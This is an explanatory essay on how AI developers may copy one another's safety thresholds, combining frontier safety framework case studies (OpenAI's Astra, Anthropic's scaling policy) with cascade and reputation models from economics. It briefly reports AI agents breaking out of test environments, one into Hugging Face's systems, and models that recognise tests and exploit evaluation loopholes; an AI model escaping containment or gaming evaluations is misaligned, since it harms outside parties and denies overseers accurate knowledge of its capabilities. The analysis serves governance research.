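# Herding on AI safety thresholds and the correlated errors it produces

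## What safety thresholds are and how their errors become correlated

A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which an AI developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt. Developers, the companies that train AI models, set most of their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that also state what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their own operations or products, set related limits on what an AI system may do without a person's approval. An organisation herds when it adopts the thresholds or limits that others chose because they chose them, regardless of its own evidence. If many organisations herd, one organisation's mistake can spread to all of them.

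Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks remain mostly voluntary, although the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

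### One threshold, from test to consequence

Frameworks have an if-then form. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two thresholds in sequence. A model first crosses a capability threshold when it could enable extreme harm if released without extra protection. The developer must then judge whether, with safeguards in place, the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or to release it.

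OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model that reaches Critical must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

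In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI had rated no model above High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first notice of a change on 7 August. After several days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, the company could not rule out Critical. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning during training and testing.

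In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and went from ordinary user access to full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

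That settled the capability question, but OpenAI still had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them. On a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the protections sufficient, restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

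Much of this rested on judgement. The definition of Critical does not specify how many systems count as "many", and when OpenAI announced its conclusion, it did not say how low the refusal rate would have had to be for it to hold Astra back. A developer facing the same choices with fewer tests and experts has an obvious reason to look at what others decided.

### Two kinds of autonomy limit

Limits on what AI may do by itself, or autonomy limits, come in two kinds that have little in common.

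One kind of threshold is a permission, which sets the actions an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) may take without a person's approval. In Astra's release, for example, a monitor pauses the task if it detects that the agent may have gone beyond its instructions. A user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action before work continues. For customers who reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Deployers also add their own permissions. A firm might let an agent draft payments but require an employee to send them.

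The other kind is a threshold on how far AI may take over AI research before new safeguards apply. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an unusually exact one. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. "Dramatically" means double the rate of progress, compared both with the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold advance in all, doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold advance.

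People notice mistakes in an agent's permissions sooner than mistakes in a research-automation threshold. An agent runs into its permissions all day, so a deployer who has set them badly will hear about it from annoyed staff or from an incident. A research-automation threshold may be crossed only once, and even that is hard to detect. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

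### What counts as an error

Suppose each danger has a level of capability above which the expected harm left by ordinary safeguards outweighs the burden of better ones. A threshold above that level is too loose, because models pass through the dangerous range without extra protection, and a threshold below it is too strict. Nobody observes the right level directly, so claims that a threshold is wrong are usually open to dispute.

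Events at OpenAI over the summer offer a possible example of a threshold that was too loose. Before OpenAI raised the alarm over Astra, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken out of their test environments at least three times in three weeks, once into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and no earlier model had a rating above High. A model could therefore cause serious harm during development while rated below the level at which the framework required its fullest protection for that stage. Another reading is that containment failed, which would not show that the threshold was wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026)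 reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

Strict safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's could slow or stop legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this includes tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of the blocked work would help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

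A threshold can also measure the wrong quantity. Moving it up or down then does not help, because it will still be too loose for some models and too strict for others. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A month earlier it had clarified its research threshold, which readers could take to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity when Anthropic meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities. The two can differ widely, since doubling the inputs to research may not double the results.

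Tests also introduce errors. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. If a test underestimates a model's capabilities, a well-placed threshold has the same effect as a loose one.

### Independent and shared errors

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together and in the same direction across organisations. Suppose five developers each have a one-in-five chance of setting a given threshold too loosely. If their errors are independent, one developer's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others have made it too. If their errors are fully shared, because all five took the threshold from one place, either all of them set it too loosely or none of them do.

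| Developers whose threshold is too loose | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 80% |
| One | 41.0% | 0% |
| Two | 20.5% | 0% |
| Three | 5.1% | 0% |
| Four | 0.6% | 0% |
| All five | 0.03% | 20% |

On average, one developer in five is wrong in both the middle and right-hand columns, which differ only in how often developers are wrong together. All five fail together about once in 3,000 cases when errors are independent and once in five when they are shared. The chance that at least one fails is 67% with independent errors but only 20% with shared ones. Shared errors are therefore safer for a weakest-link risk, whose size depends on the least careful actor, but more dangerous when a single careful developer could raise the alarm or offer a safer product. Real developers' errors fall somewhere between fully independent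 and fully shared.

Developers whose thresholds differ in wording and level can still make correlated errors if they all check those thresholds with the same faulty test. Sharing a threshold does no harm if it is set at the right level.

### Why thresholds look alike

Copying is one explanation for similar thresholds. A developer may take a rival's choice as a sign of what the rival knows. In the extreme case, this leads to an informational cascade, in which each newcomer rationally ignores its own evidence and follows earlier choices, so later choices add no new information. A developer may also copy because it doesn't want to stand alone. If it fears being stricter than its competitors, the result can be a race to the bottom, in which developers successively loosen their standards. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its goal with the first framework had been to offer an example from which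 others "might draw inspiration".

Developers may also reach the same threshold separately because they rely on the same evidence or the same evaluators. They read the same research on biological weapons and run many of the same public benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research among the outside evaluators. If an evaluator applies one method to several companies' models, any blind spot in that method will affect the results for all of them.

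Rules also make developers' thresholds more alike, though more in form than in level. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It also defines that risk for all of them, as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Both let the developer choose the level. Companies can also keep the legal version separate from their own. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. The new framework allows for the older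 policy to define catastrophic risk differently.

Only a developer that copies another's threshold is herding. A developer that relies on common evidence still follows evidence, and would change its threshold if a better test supported a different one. A developer under a rule has no choice on the point the rule covers. All three may look the same from outside, but they should leave different evidence of how they arrived at their thresholds.

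| Source of similarity | Order of adoption | Reasons the developer gives | Response to new private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Followers move after a visible leader, with no new finding in between | What other developers do; "industry practice" | Little or none until the leader moves |
| Same evidence or evaluators | Developers move at about the same time, after a shared finding, in any order | The finding, the test or the threat model | The threshold moves if the new evidence is strong enough |
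| Rules | Developers move together around a legal deadline | The statute or code | Only what the rule leaves open moves |

The order in which companies published is the easiest of these traces to observe, but it is the weakest evidence of copying. OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's, but both companies may have drawn on METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which had introduced the idea in 2023 before either published. Companies working from the same proposal would also finish at different times. The Seoul pledge then gave later adopters a shared reason to publish that was unrelated to where any rival had set its thresholds. The reasons companies give for their thresholds are better evidence, though a company that copied a rival has a strong incentive to cite science instead.

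How a developer responds to private evidence separates the cases best, because a herding developer by definition sets its own evidence aside. Economists call evidence that one decision-maker has and others cannot see, such as unpublished test results, a private signal. Because the evidence is private, outsiders rarely get to observe the response. In the Astra case, a developer acted on its own test results, but it changed the model's rating and not the definition of Critical. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework and Anthropic's revision of its biology threshold come closer, since the stated or reported reasons for both came from the company's own experience or analysis and not from a rival's policy. However, both companies wrote their frameworks early, and herding would show in later ones.

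Some cases are hard to classify. If a developer judges a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what rival systems already make possible, its limits depend on its rivals' conduct even if it copies nobody's policy. A copied threshold can also become a legal requirement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so a choice that one company made in 2023 may now be a legal duty for its competitors.

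It is still unclear whether developers and deployers copy one another's limits, whether copying makes their errors coincide, and whether coinciding errors are worse than different ones. If they are worse, one possible remedy is a common floor, which is a minimum requirement that binds everyone but leaves each free to be stricter. Hardly anyone has studied herding on AI thresholds directly. The theory comes mostly from economics and finance, and much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and regulators of older hazards, so how far they apply to AI has to be argued case by case.

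## How rational copying can settle on the wrong threshold

Organisations that copy one another for good reasons can still all arrive at the same wrong answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave a formal account of this in trying to explain why shared habits are often arbitrary and quick to change. The people in its model face no reward for conforming or penalty for standing out, and copy only because other people's choices carry information. AI developers may also have less defensible reasons for copying, but they can settle on the same wrong threshold without them.

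### Three developers in a row

Suppose AI developers decide one after another whether to permit agents that act without a person's approval. The right answer is the same for all of them, and at the outset "permit" and "forbid" are equally likely to be right. Each developer runs private tests that point to the right answer with probability *p*, which is greater than one-half, and test errors are independent between developers. Each developer sees what its predecessors chose but not their test results. It then picks the answer that looks more likely to be right, or tosses a coin if the two look equally likely.

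Let *p* be 0.7. Developer A has only its own tests to go on, so it follows them. If A permits unattended agents, developer B can infer that A's tests favoured permission. B then permits them too if its own tests agree, and tosses a coin if they don't, because the two results cancel out.

Suppose that A and B have both permitted unattended agents, but developer C's tests are unfavourable. C knows that A's tests were favourable and that B's probably were, although B may have had unfavourable results and tossed a coin. If permission is right, the probability that both would permit them is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 59.5%. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 19.5%. Before looking at its own tests, C should estimate a 59.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or about 75%, chance that permission is right. Its unfavourable tests lower that to 57%, which is still above 50%, so C permits unattended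 agents against its own evidence.

More accurate tests would not change C's decision if everyone's tests improved equally. After two permissions and one contrary result, the odds that permission is right are (1 + *p*) to (2 − *p*), which favour permission whenever *p* is above one-half.

C would have permitted unattended agents whatever its tests had shown, so developer D learns nothing from C's choice. D is therefore in the same position as C, and so is everyone after D. This is the informational cascade. Even if fifty more developers joined it, a careful observer would still put the chance that they are right at 75%, because all their choices depend on the evidence of A and B alone.

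If A and B choose differently, C can tell that their tests disagreed. C then starts afresh, as A did, and D is in B's position. This repeats with each new pair until both members of a pair make the same choice, which starts a cascade. At *p* = 0.7, the members of a pair choose differently 21% of the time, so after six developers there is a more than 99% chance that a cascade has begun.

### How often the cascade is wrong

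Any given pair starts a wrong cascade with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 and a right one with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2. Since a split only restarts the process, the long-run probability of a wrong cascade is the wrong share of the pairs that match:

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

For *p* = 0.7 this comes to 0.39/1.58, or about 25%. If eleven developers had instead decided by majority vote on their test results, they would have been wrong only 8% of the time.

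| Accuracy of each developer's tests | Wrong when deciding alone | Wrong cascade, ties broken by a coin | Wrong cascade, ties broken by own tests | Wrong majority of eleven results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 30.8% | 24.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.03% |

Copying helps each follower a little. A developer late in the line is wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for one that ignores everyone else. But copying also makes developers much more likely to all be wrong together. Eleven developers deciding alone would all be wrong about twice in a million cases. When they watch one another, all eleven are wrong in 19.5% of cases, because the rest follow if the first two choose wrongly.

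In the model, half of the wrong cascades lead to thresholds that let agents work alone when they need supervision, and the other half lead to thresholds that require approval for agents that could safely work alone. So any systematic drift towards looser thresholds must have another cause.

When B's tests contradict A's, permission and refusal look equally good to B. B loses nothing by following its own tests, but its choice can matter to others. The two tie-breaking columns in the table show that if every developer in that position followed its own tests, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25% to 16%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of research, uses this tie-breaking rule in its standard version of the model. Cascades form under either rule, but the exact error rate depends on which one the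 model uses.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same result and called this cost to others a "herd externality". In his example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, and common knowledge gives one of them a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine people have private evidence for the other restaurant, but the one person whose evidence supports the favourite arrives first and goes there. The second person's evidence cancels the first's, so she relies on the 51% odds and goes there too. She would have done so whatever her evidence, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. All hundred end up in the restaurant that their combined evidence shows is almost certainly worse.

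A well-informed leader can make followers worse off. Suppose A's tests are 71% accurate and everyone else's are 70% accurate. B follows A even when its own tests disagree, because A's evidence is stronger. Every later developer does the same, so they are all wrong whenever A is, which is 29% of the time. If A had been slightly less accurate than B, B would have used its own tests, and later developers would have had two results to learn from.

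The cost of testing has a similar effect. In the basic model, evidence is free, but tests for dangerous capabilities take money and expert time. If each developer must pay for its own tests, then according to the 2024 review, B and everyone after it will buy none, however low the price. B's results could at most bring it to a tie with A, so they are worth nothing to B. The whole line then relies on A's tests and is wrong 30% of the time, even though nobody has suppressed contrary evidence.

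### Seeing choices and seeing evidence

Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this world, in which people see only earlier choices, with one in which they also see the evidence behind those choices. People behave identically in both until the point where a cascade would begin. Suppose that A's and B's tests favour permitting unattended agents and the next eight developers' tests all point against it. If only choices are visible, all ten developers permit them. If test results are visible too, C still permits them, because two of the three results so far favour permission, and D faces a tie. The fifth developer sees three results against permission and two for it, so it refuses, as does every developer after it.

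When decision-makers can see only the choices made before them, the outcome depends on the order in which results happen to arrive. Two favourable results followed by eight unfavourable ones lead everyone to permit, but if two of the unfavourable results come first, the same ten lead everyone to refuse. When decision-makers can see the evidence itself, the order stops mattering once enough results are in, and a long enough line of them almost certainly settles on the right answer.

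AI developers are somewhere between these two worlds. They can see each other's choices in frontier safety frameworks and decisions to release models. They can also see some of the evidence in the documents that accompany a release, such as the cybersecurity results OpenAI published for Astra. Partial disclosure makes wrong cascades rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The 2024 review compares seeing one predecessor's evidence to having more accurate tests of one's own, and the table shows that more accurate tests have the same effect. A rule that required developers to publish their test results as well as their limits would have to cover most of the evidence to get the full benefit.

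Seeing how earlier choices turned out also helps less than one might expect. The review describes a case in which everyone observes the results of every choice, yet the group settles on a moderately good option and never tries a better one, because nobody wants to be the one to experiment. For autonomy limits, this suggests that a shared limit that is too strict could outlast one that is too loose, at least where harm shows up quickly and in public. If every developer permits unattended agents and they cause harm, the incidents are evidence that the limit is too loose, but if every developer requires approval, nobody finds out what the agents would have done without it.

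### Why a little public evidence can end a cascade

A cascade reflects less evidence than its size suggests, so a modest new finding can break it. In the example, C and every later developer put the chance that permission is right at 75%. If an outside laboratory then publishes a test that is also 70% accurate and points against permission, the estimate drops to 57%. If the next developer's own tests are also unfavourable, the estimate drops to 36% and the developer refuses. If they are favourable, the developer permits. The cascade is over because the developer's choice depends on its own evidence again.

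The published test could be considerably less accurate than the developers' own. Any accuracy above about 57% would be enough, however many developers had already joined the cascade, because the test only has to offset the narrow margin by which C overrode its own results. If twelve frameworks contained the same limit because of a cascade, a reader should give that limit roughly the weight of two developers' tests.

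Repeated public evidence breaks cascades and makes the final one more likely to be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a line of a thousand people with evidence that is 75% accurate. Without public evidence, the line ends in the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public release over the whole line raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

Once a cascade has begun, public evidence can only help the developers who have yet to choose, because earlier choices no longer provide new information. But public evidence released before anyone has chosen can do harm. If a shared test with 71% accuracy came out before A's decision, every developer would follow it regardless of their private tests, and the threshold would be wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. An early public benchmark that is only slightly more accurate than developers' private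 tests may therefore leave later developers worse informed.

Even a suspicion that the right choice has changed can end a cascade. In a numerical example from the 1992 paper, there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes after the hundredth person has acted. Behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time, almost twice as often as the right choice changes. AI developers have reason to suspect such a change with each new generation of models, since a limit that suited last year's agents may not suit this year's. Cascades over AI thresholds might therefore be short, but the next one could still settle on the wrong threshold.

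Among the paper's historical examples, tonsillectomy is the closest to a professional safety standard. For decades surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without support from controlled studies. In the late 1960s and 1970s the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden, and rates later fell. One would expect cascades to produce this pattern of local conformity, large differences between places and eventual reversal. The case is only suggestive, because doctors may have had other reasons to follow their colleagues, and the three economists offer it as an illustration, not a test.

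Cascades are fragile, which offers a way to tell them from other kinds of conformity. If developers share a limit because of a cascade, a single credible result should be enough to make some of them change it. A small finding should not have this effect when they share the limit because they fear the consequences of being different, since each new adopter strengthens the pressure to conform.

### Limits on a continuous scale

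The most serious objection to applying the model to thresholds is that a cascade depends on yes-or-no choices revealing little about what each developer knows, while many limits are, or could be, numbers. Suppose that each developer publishes a number between 0 and 1 instead of permitting or forbidding unattended agents. The right number is 1 if unattended agents are safe and 0 if they are not, and a developer's loss is the square of the difference between its number and the right one. Each developer then minimizes its expected loss by publishing its own estimate of the probability that such agents are safe.

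If A's tests are favourable, it publishes 0.70. B then publishes 0.84 if its tests agree with A's and 0.50 if they don't. C can therefore infer B's test result from the number, without wondering whether B tossed a coin. Later developers can infer every earlier result in the same way. The eleventh developer can thus use all eleven results, including its own, and its chance of leaning the wrong way is 8%, the same as for a majority vote.

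*On the convergence of informational cascades* (Lee, 1993) established the general conditions under which a sequence of choices must converge on the right one. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) relies on this result to conclude that rational people who can choose any point on a continuous scale almost surely reach the truth eventually. The objection also applies in finance. *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* (Romano, 2009) concludes that the standard models hardly fit capital markets, partly because investors choose how much to invest, not just whether to.

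A continuous scale doesn't always prevent cascades. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, constructed a simple counterexample, and Banerjee had already found that people who can choose any point on a line may herd on the wrong one. In Banerjee's model only one point is rewarded, and a choice close to it earns no more than one far away. People therefore don't adjust their choices slightly to reflect their evidence, so their choices reveal less of it. Whether AI thresholds resemble this depends on the hazard. Often a slightly loose limit is only slightly worse than the right one. But if danger sets in abruptly at some level of capability, a threshold just above that level may protect no better than one far above it.

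Developers also mostly don't use the fine gradations available to them, though the objection assumes they do. OpenAI's framework has only two levels, and a deployer either requires approval for a payment or doesn't. Even Anthropic's numerical threshold for automated research is a round figure, double the rate of progress. If one company's evidence suggested 1.8 and another's suggested 2.3, both might write "double", and a third company could not tell from their policies that the evidence differed. The 2024 review cites evidence that investors similarly restrict their orders to round numbers.

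The review concludes that with any finite set of options, a cascade eventually begins and has some chance of being wrong. More options reduce the danger but don't remove it. Eyster and Rabin derive an upper limit on the probability that rational people choosing among evenly spaced options settle on the one at the wrong extreme. For developers whose tests are 70% accurate, their formula gives a limit of 43% with two options and less than 9% with four. A herd could still settle on an intermediate tier, but that would be a smaller mistake. This is a reason to prefer frameworks with several tiers, although an extra option sometimes backfires. According to the review, an attractive middle option can draw people in before they use their own evidence.

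Even a truly continuous limit has endpoints. No developer can let an agent run unsupervised for less than zero time, so developers with bad evidence and developers with terrible evidence both choose zero. In the review's example, choices are capped at three-quarters of the scale, so everyone whose estimate exceeds the cap chooses the cap, and a cascade can form there.

A published number reflects the company's evidence, but also how much risk the company will accept and what it would lose by delaying. A rival that sees an unusually strict limit can't easily tell whether it came from alarming test results or a cautious board. C can infer from 0.50 that B's tests were contrary only because C knows B's preferences exactly. Without that knowledge, a continuous limit carries some information about the evidence behind it, but less than Lee's result requires.

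### Followers who count every copy

Rational followers know when they are in a cascade. They recognise that the tenth identical choice gives them no more information than the second, so a small finding can change their minds. Eyster and Rabin doubted that people reason so carefully. They modelled naive followers, who treat every earlier choice as though it reflected only that person's private evidence, forgetting that the person also saw what others chose.

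This mistake distorts thresholds even when developers can choose any value on a continuous scale. B's threshold combines A's evidence with B's own. C treats A's and B's thresholds as independent findings, so it counts A's evidence twice. D counts it four times, because it enters once through A's threshold, once through B's and twice through C's. The count doubles with each further developer, so the eleventh counts A's evidence 512 times. This gives A's evidence as much weight as the evidence of the other ten developers combined, including the eleventh's own.

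Eyster and Rabin simulated lines of people whose private evidence ranged from worthless to nearly conclusive and who could choose any number between 0 and 1. Rational followers always reach the truth eventually under these conditions, but naive followers converged on complete certainty in the wrong answer in about 11% of the lines. By the tenth person, 11% of naive followers had put the probability of the true answer at 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of rational ones.

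Seeing what others did never leaves rational followers worse off on average, but it can hurt naive ones. If losses rise steeply enough with the size of an error, naive followers do worse in the long run than people who ignore all evidence and choose the midpoint. Losses from unsafe AI could well rise that steeply, since a badly misplaced threshold may do far more harm than several slightly misplaced ones.

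Herds of naive copiers are also less fragile than rational herds. Rational people are rarely both confident and wrong. If two answers start out equally likely, a rational person has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of the wrong one. Naive followers, however, grow more certain as the herd grows, even if it is wrong, so a modest public finding no longer moves them. A developer copies naively when it cites a dozen similar frameworks as a dozen reasons for its own limit, though most of them followed the first two. The phrase "industry practice" makes this mistake easy because it doesn't show which developers copied others.

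How often developers reason this way is an empirical question. In laboratory experiments, people also rely too much on their own evidence, which makes cascades rarer. The 2024 review treats this overconfidence as useful to the group because people who act on their private evidence give later observers something to learn from, even if they would have done better to copy.

### What later theory keeps

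Part of the 1992 result has held up through thirty years of variations on the model. The 2024 review finds that across a wide range of models, people come to act alike, and learning is slower than it should be because people don't make their choices to inform those who come later. The complete and permanent halt in learning is less robust. For example, it disappears if people occasionally receive evidence strong enough to outweigh the choices of any number of predecessors. AI developers sometimes receive such evidence, as OpenAI did in its tests of Astra.

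For safety thresholds, it may matter little whether developers learn slowly or not at all. The theorems showing that learners eventually reach the truth assume an endless sequence of decision-makers, but only about a dozen developers have published frameworks, and their models change within months. An error that would not be corrected until the thirtieth developer is therefore permanent in practice.

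Real developers can also choose when to act, while people in the basic model act in a fixed order. The review describes a version in which everyone may wait and nobody knows how good the others' evidence is. The best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting and moves first, and all the others follow at once. Their agreement looks like a broad consensus but rests on one person's evidence. A burst of similar policies soon after a leading developer publishes its own would fit this pattern, though a joint commitment like the Seoul pledge could also produce such a burst.

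Developers also revise their thresholds, which gives them further chances to learn from one another, but whether they do depends on who observes whom. According to the review, repeated choices can still settle on the wrong answer in a "royal family" network, where everyone observes a small group that does not observe everyone in return. If the small group starts with misleading evidence, the others may follow it, and the small group never sees their contrary evidence. Groups learn better when nobody has too large an audience and members observe each other. Smaller developers and deployers are likely to read Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks closely. If those two companies pay little attention to what smaller firms find when setting their own limits, they may never see the evidence most likely to correct a shared mistake that they started.

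## Copying for reputation, legal cover and shared protection

Followers in a cascade believe that the choice they copy is probably right. A developer can also copy a threshold that it believes is probably wrong, because it may suffer less for a mistake that its rivals have also made. The developer's managers look less incompetent, a court may accept that it took reasonable care, and a regulator may be unwilling to halt a whole industry.

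### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may mimic one another and ignore good private information. In their model, manager A and then manager B decide whether to make the same investment. Each is either skilled or unskilled, but nobody, including the managers, knows which. A skilled manager's research contains real information, while an unskilled manager's is noise. The managers care only about their employers' opinion of them, which the employers revise once they learn whether the investment was good.

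Skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes because they study the same facts and fail to foresee the same events. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes a version of this argument in which two skilled managers always reach the same conclusion, while unskilled ones err independently.

Suppose that half of all managers are skilled, that a skilled manager's research is right 80% of the time, and that an unskilled manager's is right half the time. Good and bad investments are equally common. If employers assume that both managers follow their own research, Bayes' rule gives the following opinions of B:

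| Outcome for B | Probability that B is skilled, in employers' eyes |
|---|---|
| Right, and A was right | 65% |
| Right, but A was wrong | 53% |
| Wrong, and A was wrong | 46% |
| Wrong, but A was right | 13% |

If B's research contradicts A's, B thinks the two are equally likely to be right. B would get an average rating of 33% by following its own research and 56% by copying A, so it copies. Employers who realize this learn nothing from B's choice and keep their original estimate of 50%, which is still better for B than 33%. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that conformity keeps employers unsure of a manager's ability, and that in a longer line of managers, everyone imitates the first.

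Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, trace the idea to Keynes, who wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This isn't true of the managers in the table, since B does better by being right alone than by being wrong with A. But it would be true in this example if skilled managers' research were right less than 75% of the time. Weak evidence therefore makes it more attractive to be wrong with others, which matters for AI because tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature.

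Scharfstein and Stein thought the result depended on skilled managers making the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, B would get an average rating of 45% whether it copied A or not. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that B is indifferent only because the starting odds are even. If the investment starts with a 55% chance of being good, A invests and B's research is unfavourable, B expects a rating of 47% from copying and 43% from refusing. When enough managers decide in turn, this kind of herding is certain to begin whatever the starting odds.

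Some evidence suggests that reputation affects real choices. Devenow and Welch report a study by the economist John Graham of investment newsletters, many of which follow a market leader, Value Line. Newsletters with high reputations but low ability were more likely to follow it, which fits the idea that they had a good name to protect and little information of their own.

For the model to apply to AI, the people who set thresholds must care how competent they look to employers, investors or officials, and those observers must expect competent developers to agree. Both conditions are plausible, especially since developers read much of the same research. The model also assumes that observers eventually learn who was right, which is more doubtful because nobody may ever test a strict limit that all developers share. But B would have a reason to copy even if observers never learned this. In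 the example, employers who never found out how the investment turned out would put the chance that B is skilled at 60% if B agreed with A and 33% if B disagreed.

The model leaves out reputations for caution, although outsiders want to know how much risk a developer will accept as well as how good its tests are. A developer may look timid if it alone is too strict, and reckless if it alone is too loose. Reputation could therefore discourage a developer more from setting the loosest threshold than from setting the strictest, if outsiders can compare developers' thresholds.

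### Keeping to an inferior standard

A manager may also avoid a method known to be better. *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) models managers who know more about their own ability than the market does and who choose between an industry standard and a superior innovation. Because luck affects everyone's results, the market judges managers by comparing them, and the comparison is more accurate for those who use the standard. Managers whose results look poor enough suffer a sudden loss, such as dismissal.

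Most managers keep to the standard, which makes it easier to compare them accurately. A manager of average ability would probably keep her job after an accurate comparison but might lose it after a noisy one. Very able managers have less to fear from noise, and very weak ones may need it to keep their jobs, so both are more likely to innovate.

An AI developer could face this choice if it found a better quantity to base a threshold on. Outsiders can easily compare developers' scores on a familiar benchmark, but they can learn little from a score on a new test until other developers use that test too. If Zwiebel's argument applies, new kinds of threshold should come mainly from the strongest and weakest developers. The argument holds only if apparent failure brings a sharp penalty, such as losing a chief executive or a major customer. A developer whose investors tolerate some bad results has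 less reason to keep to the standard.

Pay can strengthen the incentive to copy. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model in which an investor's pay falls when a benchmark does well, so she moves her portfolio closer to the benchmark than the information it appears to reflect would justify. Employers may have good reasons to offer such contracts, which discourage laziness and deter incompetent applicants. An AI company that rewarded managers for keeping up with rivals' releases could likewise discourage them from setting a safety threshold that delayed its own releases.

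Sometimes most members of a group dislike a standard without knowing that the others dislike it too. *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* (Neill, 2005) models people who want to follow the majority's preference but must infer it from behaviour. They can all conform to a norm that most of them privately reject. But when people care about the size of the majority, a visible minority frees others to depart from the norm. If several developers openly used different thresholds, others that doubt the usual one but assume their rivals believe in it might feel free to depart from it too.

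### Custom as a legal defence

American negligence law requires a company to take the care that a reasonable company would take in the circumstances. Evidence that the company followed industry custom supports its defence, because it suggests that the company did what informed people thought sensible and that doing more may have been impractical. A developer can benefit from this defence even if it doubts the custom.

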